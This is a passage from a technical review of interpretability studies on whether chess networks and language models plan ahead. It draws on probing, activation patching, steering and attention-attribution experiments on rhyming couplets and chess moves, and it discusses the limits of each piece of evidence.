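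The study is a single-author preprint. Its results come mainly from one size of model, although early checks on a smaller and a larger version were consistent with them. Hand-written rules selected most of the positions. Because Maia-3 is trained to predict human moves, a higher rating makes it imitate stronger players, which may not be the same as trying harder to win. A network trained to win, like Leela's, might use its layers differently.

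### A head that seemed to detect forks

Litman had earlier studied a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, in which the head L5H5 at first looked like a knight-fork detector. Ablating it in 100 positions with a knight fork lowered the fork's raw score by 2.78 on average. Ablating any other head in that layer changed the score by no more than 0.14.

A knight made the fork in all of those positions, so the effect could have come from the fork or from the knight. Across 250 pawn forks, ablating L5H5 changed the score by only 0.10, and in the opposite direction. The head therefore did not respond to forks in general.

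Further tests used knight moves that were not forks. They sorted these by whether the move was good or bad and whether it attacked something:

| Knight move | Average change in score without L5H5 |
|---|---|
| Good, attacks a piece | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
| Bad, attacks a piece | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

Removing L5H5 made the network rate bad moves higher, especially those with no purpose. Under the new interpretation, the head grades knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones. It still affects a single fork more than a single pointless move, so "mainly" is accurate only because bad, quiet moves are much more common than forks.

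The first ablation result was correct, but it did not fully support the conclusion because every test position shared two features. The same problem would arise if ablating a late head made the network worse at choosing moves whose benefits come much later. Those moves might also be unusually quiet or safe, and the head might respond to that instead. A test of long-term evaluation would need to compare moves that are equally quiet and safe but differ in how soon their benefits come.

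### Strategic concepts in deeper layers

Some features of a chess position tend to matter for many moves. For example, a knight on an outpost sits deep in the opponent's half, is protected by a pawn, and is hard to drive away. If late layers evaluated long-term strategy using human concepts such as outposts, a probe should be able to find those concepts there.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six chess concepts, including outposts, control of the centre and open lines, in a transformer with 18 layers and 270 million parameters. The network reads a position as a string of text followed by a possible move. The best of three kinds of probe identified most concepts with about 80% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5. By layer 15, accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

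Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" that support strong play but do not match human concepts. The study did not test for future moves, so it does not directly support the idea that these layers represent future moves instead of the present board. The network may equally have finished using the human concepts by then. Once it has used control of the centre to rate a move, it no longer needs to keep that information in a readable form.

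The probe results are also open to doubt. The probes covered only four layers and were trained on only 240 Chess960 positions and fewer than 1,500 standard ones. Two of the three kinds of probe read only the vector at the last token, which represents the move, so they would miss a concept stored elsewhere. The third kind read all 79 tokens but identified the concepts in standard positions with only 57% to 67% accuracy, worse than the other two. It could in principle have done about as well as they did by using only the last token, so its low accuracy probably reflects poor training and cannot show that the information was missing.

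Even if the decline were reliable, we would not know what the deeper layers do instead, because Lomasov and colleagues did not alter the network's internal values to see whether its moves changed. To support the planning interpretation, a probe would have to predict features of the position several moves later, and do so more accurately from layer 15 than from layer 5. It would also have to outperform a probe given only the current board, since an outpost on the board now will often still be there five moves later.

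## Interventions on planning in language models

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a particular sound, so researchers know roughly which word a planning model would need to represent. Suppose a model receives the first line of a couplet from Ma and Rui, "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and continues "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It may have represented "night" before it wrote "and", then chosen the words in between to lead there. Or it may have written most of the line without regard to its ending and retrieved the sound of "fright" only when a rhyme was due. Researchers can't tell which happened from the couplet alone.

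In both cases, later positions use information that the model stored at earlier ones. This alone doesn't show planning, because information can be useful later even if the model didn't compute it for that purpose.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why stored information turns out to be useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something that does not help with the next token but will help with a later one. For example, it might prepare a list of rhymes at a line break, where they hardly help to predict the next word, "and". Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to be useful later. For example, a model might represent a mood of fear to predict "fright", and that representation might later help it predict "dawn".

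Ordinary training encourages both. Let ℓⱼ be the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ the model's parameters as used at position i. Training adjusts the parameters according to the sum

Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs with i ≤ j

The terms with i < j reward a computation at one position for reducing errors at later positions. Myopic training drops these terms and keeps only those with i = j. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training no longer shapes the computations at those positions to help later ones. The myopia gap is the myopic model's prediction loss minus the ordinary model's, and measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

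Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The network doesn't need sin(10xₙ) at position n, but if it stores the sine there, later positions only have to add ten stored values instead of computing ten sines at once. The table shows the loss divided by p, which is 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero.

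| Probability that the switch is on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss with myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

With p = 0.01, a stored sine has a 90% chance of never being useful (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but the ordinary network learned to store it. Probes confirmed this. They could read only the current position's sine after the first layer, but could also read the earlier ones after the second.

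### How much models prepare for later text

On ordinary text, the gap between standard and myopic training was small. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with standard training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context.

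In a further test, a model received the ordinary model's stored information and optimized only its own next-token predictions. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little next-token accuracy by preparing for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

The gap also grew with model size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, these training runs started from models that had already received ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect performance lost in undoing what the models had learned.

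The myopia gap does not measure planning as defined here. A model can pre-cache without planning, since a stored sine represents no future step and does not affect the present output. A model can also plan without pre-caching. In the earlier example, a representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" immediately, so even myopic training would reward it. The gap is also an average over all tokens, so it would hardly change if a model planned only in rare cases, such as the ends of verses.

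How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal vectors into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes contained about later tokens. The information declined steadily with distance on text generated by a grammar, but stayed comparatively high on a task that models can solve by working backward. These measurements don't show whether the model uses the information.

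### A rhyme word that is active before its line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports evidence that a language model uses information about words it has not yet written. The Anthropic team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's feed-forward networks with features that researchers can label, suppress or strengthen. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), the team gave the model a first line ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

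Suppressing and adding such features changed the line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes one example in which the model first wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" when the "rabbit" features were suppressed. The words before the rhyme changed too, as Hanna and Ameisen's second condition for planning requires. The equivalent in the fright and night couplet would be to suppress "night" at the line break and find that the model no longer writes about dawn ending something.

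Lindsey and colleagues also added a feature for an unrelated word to 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of them. In the poem where they varied the position of the intervention, it worked only at the line break. These results are good evidence of lookahead, though they come from few examples in one proprietary model. They found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not plan in the other half, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

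Lindsey and colleagues' method also did not explain how attention patterns form, which is an important part of the mechanism. They drew attribution graphs, which trace how one feature influences another. To keep these influences linear, they held the attention patterns fixed at the values the model had computed. A graph could therefore show that information travelled from the line break to a later word, but not why a head attended to the line break.

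### Explaining why a head attends to a position

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step a few months later. Their method relies on the fact that queries and keys are linear functions of the vectors they come from. If the vector at the attending position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the vector at the attended position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ, then

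score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the score, and the full version adds terms for biases and for whatever the features miss. HeadVis, described earlier, breaks down attention scores in a similar way.

Suppose a head at "the", just before "night", gives the line break a score of 5, and 4 of those 5 points come from a feature for "a rhyme is due" paired with a feature for "night". That would be evidence that the head attends there because of a planned word. If the points came instead from a feature that marks any line break, that would suggest the head attends to line breaks in general. Kamath and colleagues did not apply the method to poems, so we don't know which explanation fits Haiku better.

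One of their examples shows that treating attention patterns as fixed can hide part of a model's computation. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information from "banana" influences the answer, and the features that supply it don't clearly explain why the answers differ. But different heads carry the information in each case. "Concordance heads" attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and "discordance heads" attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, their attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", which shows that where the heads attended was part of how the model compared the colours.

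The method explains attention scores rather than weights. A score of 5 against 63 zeros gives a weight of 0.70, but the weight falls to 0.11 if another position scores 7. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Heads also compensated for one another. In a prompt where the model had to repeat an aunt's name, the researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating it. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads.

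### A handoff to the line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui used activation patching, which doesn't require training a transcoder, on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In one of their five pairs of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other, and both prompts continue with "and hoped that". They ran the "fright" prompt but replaced the vectors at one position with those from the "fear" prompt. If the model then wrote "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", the replacement had changed the rhyme.

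The table shows how often this happened, in per cent, when they replaced the vectors at all layers.

| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, while the effect of patching the line break rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33, a change they call a handoff. Probes also found rhyme information at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but replacing that information had almost no effect, so probes alone would have suggested a plan at the line break that these models don't use.

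Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that carry the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching single heads in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how much attention the line break gives to the rhyme word and patched the highest-ranked ones together.

Patching the three heads with weights of about 0.95 to 0.99 did almost nothing. Patching these together with the fourth and fifth heads, which had much lower weights, changed the rhyme in 46% of cases, or 73% of the peak effect of replacing the whole vector at one layer. The weights were therefore useful for choosing which heads to test but a poor measure of how much each one mattered.

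To isolate the route from the rhyme word, Ma and Rui next changed only the vector at that word, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted them into an otherwise unaltered run. This time the five heads reached 57%, or 90% of the reference effect, and randomly chosen heads had no effect. These percentages are uncertain because there were only five prompt pairs.

This procedure used attention to find candidates and patching to confirm them. In Leela's network, patching came first and identified the attention head L12H12, and removing one of that head's attention weights was enough to affect the move.

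The handoff does not establish planning, because the five heads could be moving only the sound of "fright", which is information about the text so far, rather than a representation of "night". The prompts already contained the first words of the second line, and the researchers counted only its final rhyme. A model that chose the rhyme only at the end of the line, using a sound stored at the line break, could produce the same result.

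### Whether the words before the rhyme change

Maar and colleagues tested the intervening words directly, in 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected lines and averaged the model's vectors at a chosen position. They then steered the model by adding

1.5 × (average for the target family − average for the original family)

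to the vector at that position. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, although the effect was weaker in some that rhymed poorly. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The effect at the last word is compatible with improvisation, because any model that looks back for the sound to match will be misled if that sound changes.

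The regeneration test by Maar and colleagues is more informative. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. Given only "and hoped that dawn would end the", a model might still write "night" because the line suits that ending. In all 23 models, the word supplied belonged to the right rhyme family more often than to other families. When the researchers had steered the model towards a different rhyme, the resulting lines favoured that rhyme about as strongly.

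The models had therefore written lines that made the rhyme more likely, which is evidence of planning in the sense used here. A shared topic could explain part of the effect. Many words ending in "-ight" relate to light and darkness, so a vector averaged over such lines may also steer the model towards that topic. A line about darkness suits "night" whether or not the model has represented the word. Steering towards the topic without the rhyme would be a useful control.

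Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. Steering from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart" made the models write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. The steering vector might change the article directly as well as through the noun, but the result agrees with the verse experiments.

### Constant attention with a varying effect

Maar and colleagues also traced which heads carry the plan in Gemma2 9B. They steered at the line break and examined places in the second line where this strongly changed the next word. In one couplet, the first line ends in "pain" and the model favours "in vain" as the ending. After steering, it favours "quite sick". The researchers subtracted the raw score of "in" from that of "quite":

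| Condition | Score difference |
|---|---|
| No steering | −3.37 |
| Steering | 4.77 |
| No steering, but two heads patched with their outputs under steering | 1.47 |

The two heads, L30H3 and L31H15, reproduced (1.47 + 3.37) / (4.77 + 3.37), or 59%, of the change. In the other three couplets they reproduced 66% to 93%. These percentages are based on the first word of the new ending, which in these examples comes before the rhyme, so the heads help carry out the plan and do not just supply the final word.

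An attention map could show where these two heads find the rhyme, but not when it affects the text. At every word of the second line, both heads attend in the same pattern to the last word of the first line and to the line break. Yet they make a significant difference to the next word only at some positions, usually near the end of the line. Since the attention pattern stays the same, this variation probably comes from how later layers use the information the heads retrieve. Maar and colleagues found that feed-forward networks in layers 30 to 39 turn this information into specific words.

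These heads contributed little when the model answered questions, where another head, L39H13, seemed important. So a head that carries a plan in one task may not do so in others.

### Large shifts in attention without reliable rhymes

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, measured how attention responds when an intervention changes the rhyme. "Prolepsis" is the paper's term for an early commitment that attention heads sustain and no later layer corrects. The paper tested two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with a suppress-and-inject test modelled on Anthropic's:

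1. Give the model a four-line poem that stops just before its final word. In one example, the third line ends in "about".
2. Suppress the features for the natural rhyme group, here words like "about" and "out".
3. Inject a feature for a word from another group, here "around".
4. Repeat this at every position and record the probability of "around" as the next word.

In Gemma, intervening at the final token of the prompt raised the probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while intervening at any other position left it unchanged. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called this final token the planning site. A corrected version from July states that Anthropic's site was the line break, where the same intervention has no effect in these models.

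To find the heads that route the decision, Jacopin steered at the earlier rhyme word and measured how much attention the final position gave to it. L21H5 changed most, falling from 0.316 to 0.270, while L20H6 rose from 0.107 to 0.134. Jacopin interprets this as one head disengaging from the natural rhyme while another picks up the new one. These figures come from a single prompt and measure how steering changed attention, so they do not show that the heads caused anything. In the position sweep, steering anywhere before the final token left the probability of "around" unchanged, so attention to the rhyme word may have shifted without affecting the choice of word. Ablating L21H5 and counting the rhymes would test its role more directly.

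The comparison with Llama gives reason not to read much into the size of a shift in attention. Across four prompts, Llama's attention changed more in total than Gemma's, yet Llama rhymes unreliably. The change was spread over many heads, and a different head changed most on each prompt. Llama's total may be larger partly because it has 512 heads and Gemma has 208. The total also gives equal weight to heads that matter and heads whose output has no effect.

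Jacopin suggests that Llama, with 16 layers, can find rhyming words but is too shallow to commit to one, while Gemma, with 26, can do both. The paper now presents this as a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data and design. The evidence from skipping layers is weak, because Gemma rhymed in none of ten couplets without layers 22 to 25, but in only two with all its layers intact.

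### Changing the next word without changing the rhyme

Jacopin's second paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, shows why the final token stood out. It repeated the test on seven model and transcoder combinations, using four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The effect again peaked at the final token in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. But when the paper injected random features instead of rhyme features, the words those features promote also became most likely when the injection was at the final token. An intervention there affects the next word most directly, whatever the feature represents, so the location of the peak is little evidence about planning. The rhyme features did have a much larger effect than random ones in the two combinations where steering worked well.

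A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ended the prompts at the line break before the last line, intervened there, and let the models write the whole line. Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with "around", but the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with the original poem.

The scoring could easily have led to a different conclusion. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but some of these just repeated "around" at the end. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the number ending in that rhyme group fell from 17 to 0.

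Jacopin selected the features used in these interventions because they make the model write particular words, so the interventions could miss a plan that the model represents in another way. A final experiment avoided this problem by patching Gemma 2 2B without using features. Two poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, and Jacopin replaced the vectors at the following line break in one poem with those from the other. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The difference is not statistically significant, and the experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

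This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B does not store its rhyme at the line break. It is not evidence against all planning, because the patch left the last word of the third line intact, and both Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui found the effective information at that word in most models. At later positions, the model could still get the rhyme from that word and use it to choose the words leading up to the ending.

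### How common planning is

The estimates depend heavily on which evidence counts as planning:

| Evidence | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme | All 23 models of Maar and colleagues; most of Ma and Rui's 14, but weak or absent in the two smallest Qwen3 models |
| The words before the rhyme make it more likely | All 23 models of Maar and colleagues, more weakly in small ones |
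| Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |

The first kind of evidence is common but does not rule out improvisation. The second fits the definition used here most closely and suggests that a modest form of planning is widespread. It is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grows stronger with scale in Qwen3 models. Maar and colleagues also cite earlier work that found planning representations in particular models, including a 2024 study by Men and colleagues.

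The third kind is rare, and size alone does not explain it. Gemma2 9B relies on the line break, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Planning does not require the line break, since a model can keep the same information at the rhyme word. Training also matters, because Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

A model that can plan may not do so most of the time. Verse and short answers make a particular later word unusually predictable. Ma and Rui probed models continuing ordinary text and could predict the word eight tokens ahead no better than from word frequencies alone. Such a probe could miss a plan for a general idea, but these results give little reason to expect that models routinely select specific words that far ahead in prose.
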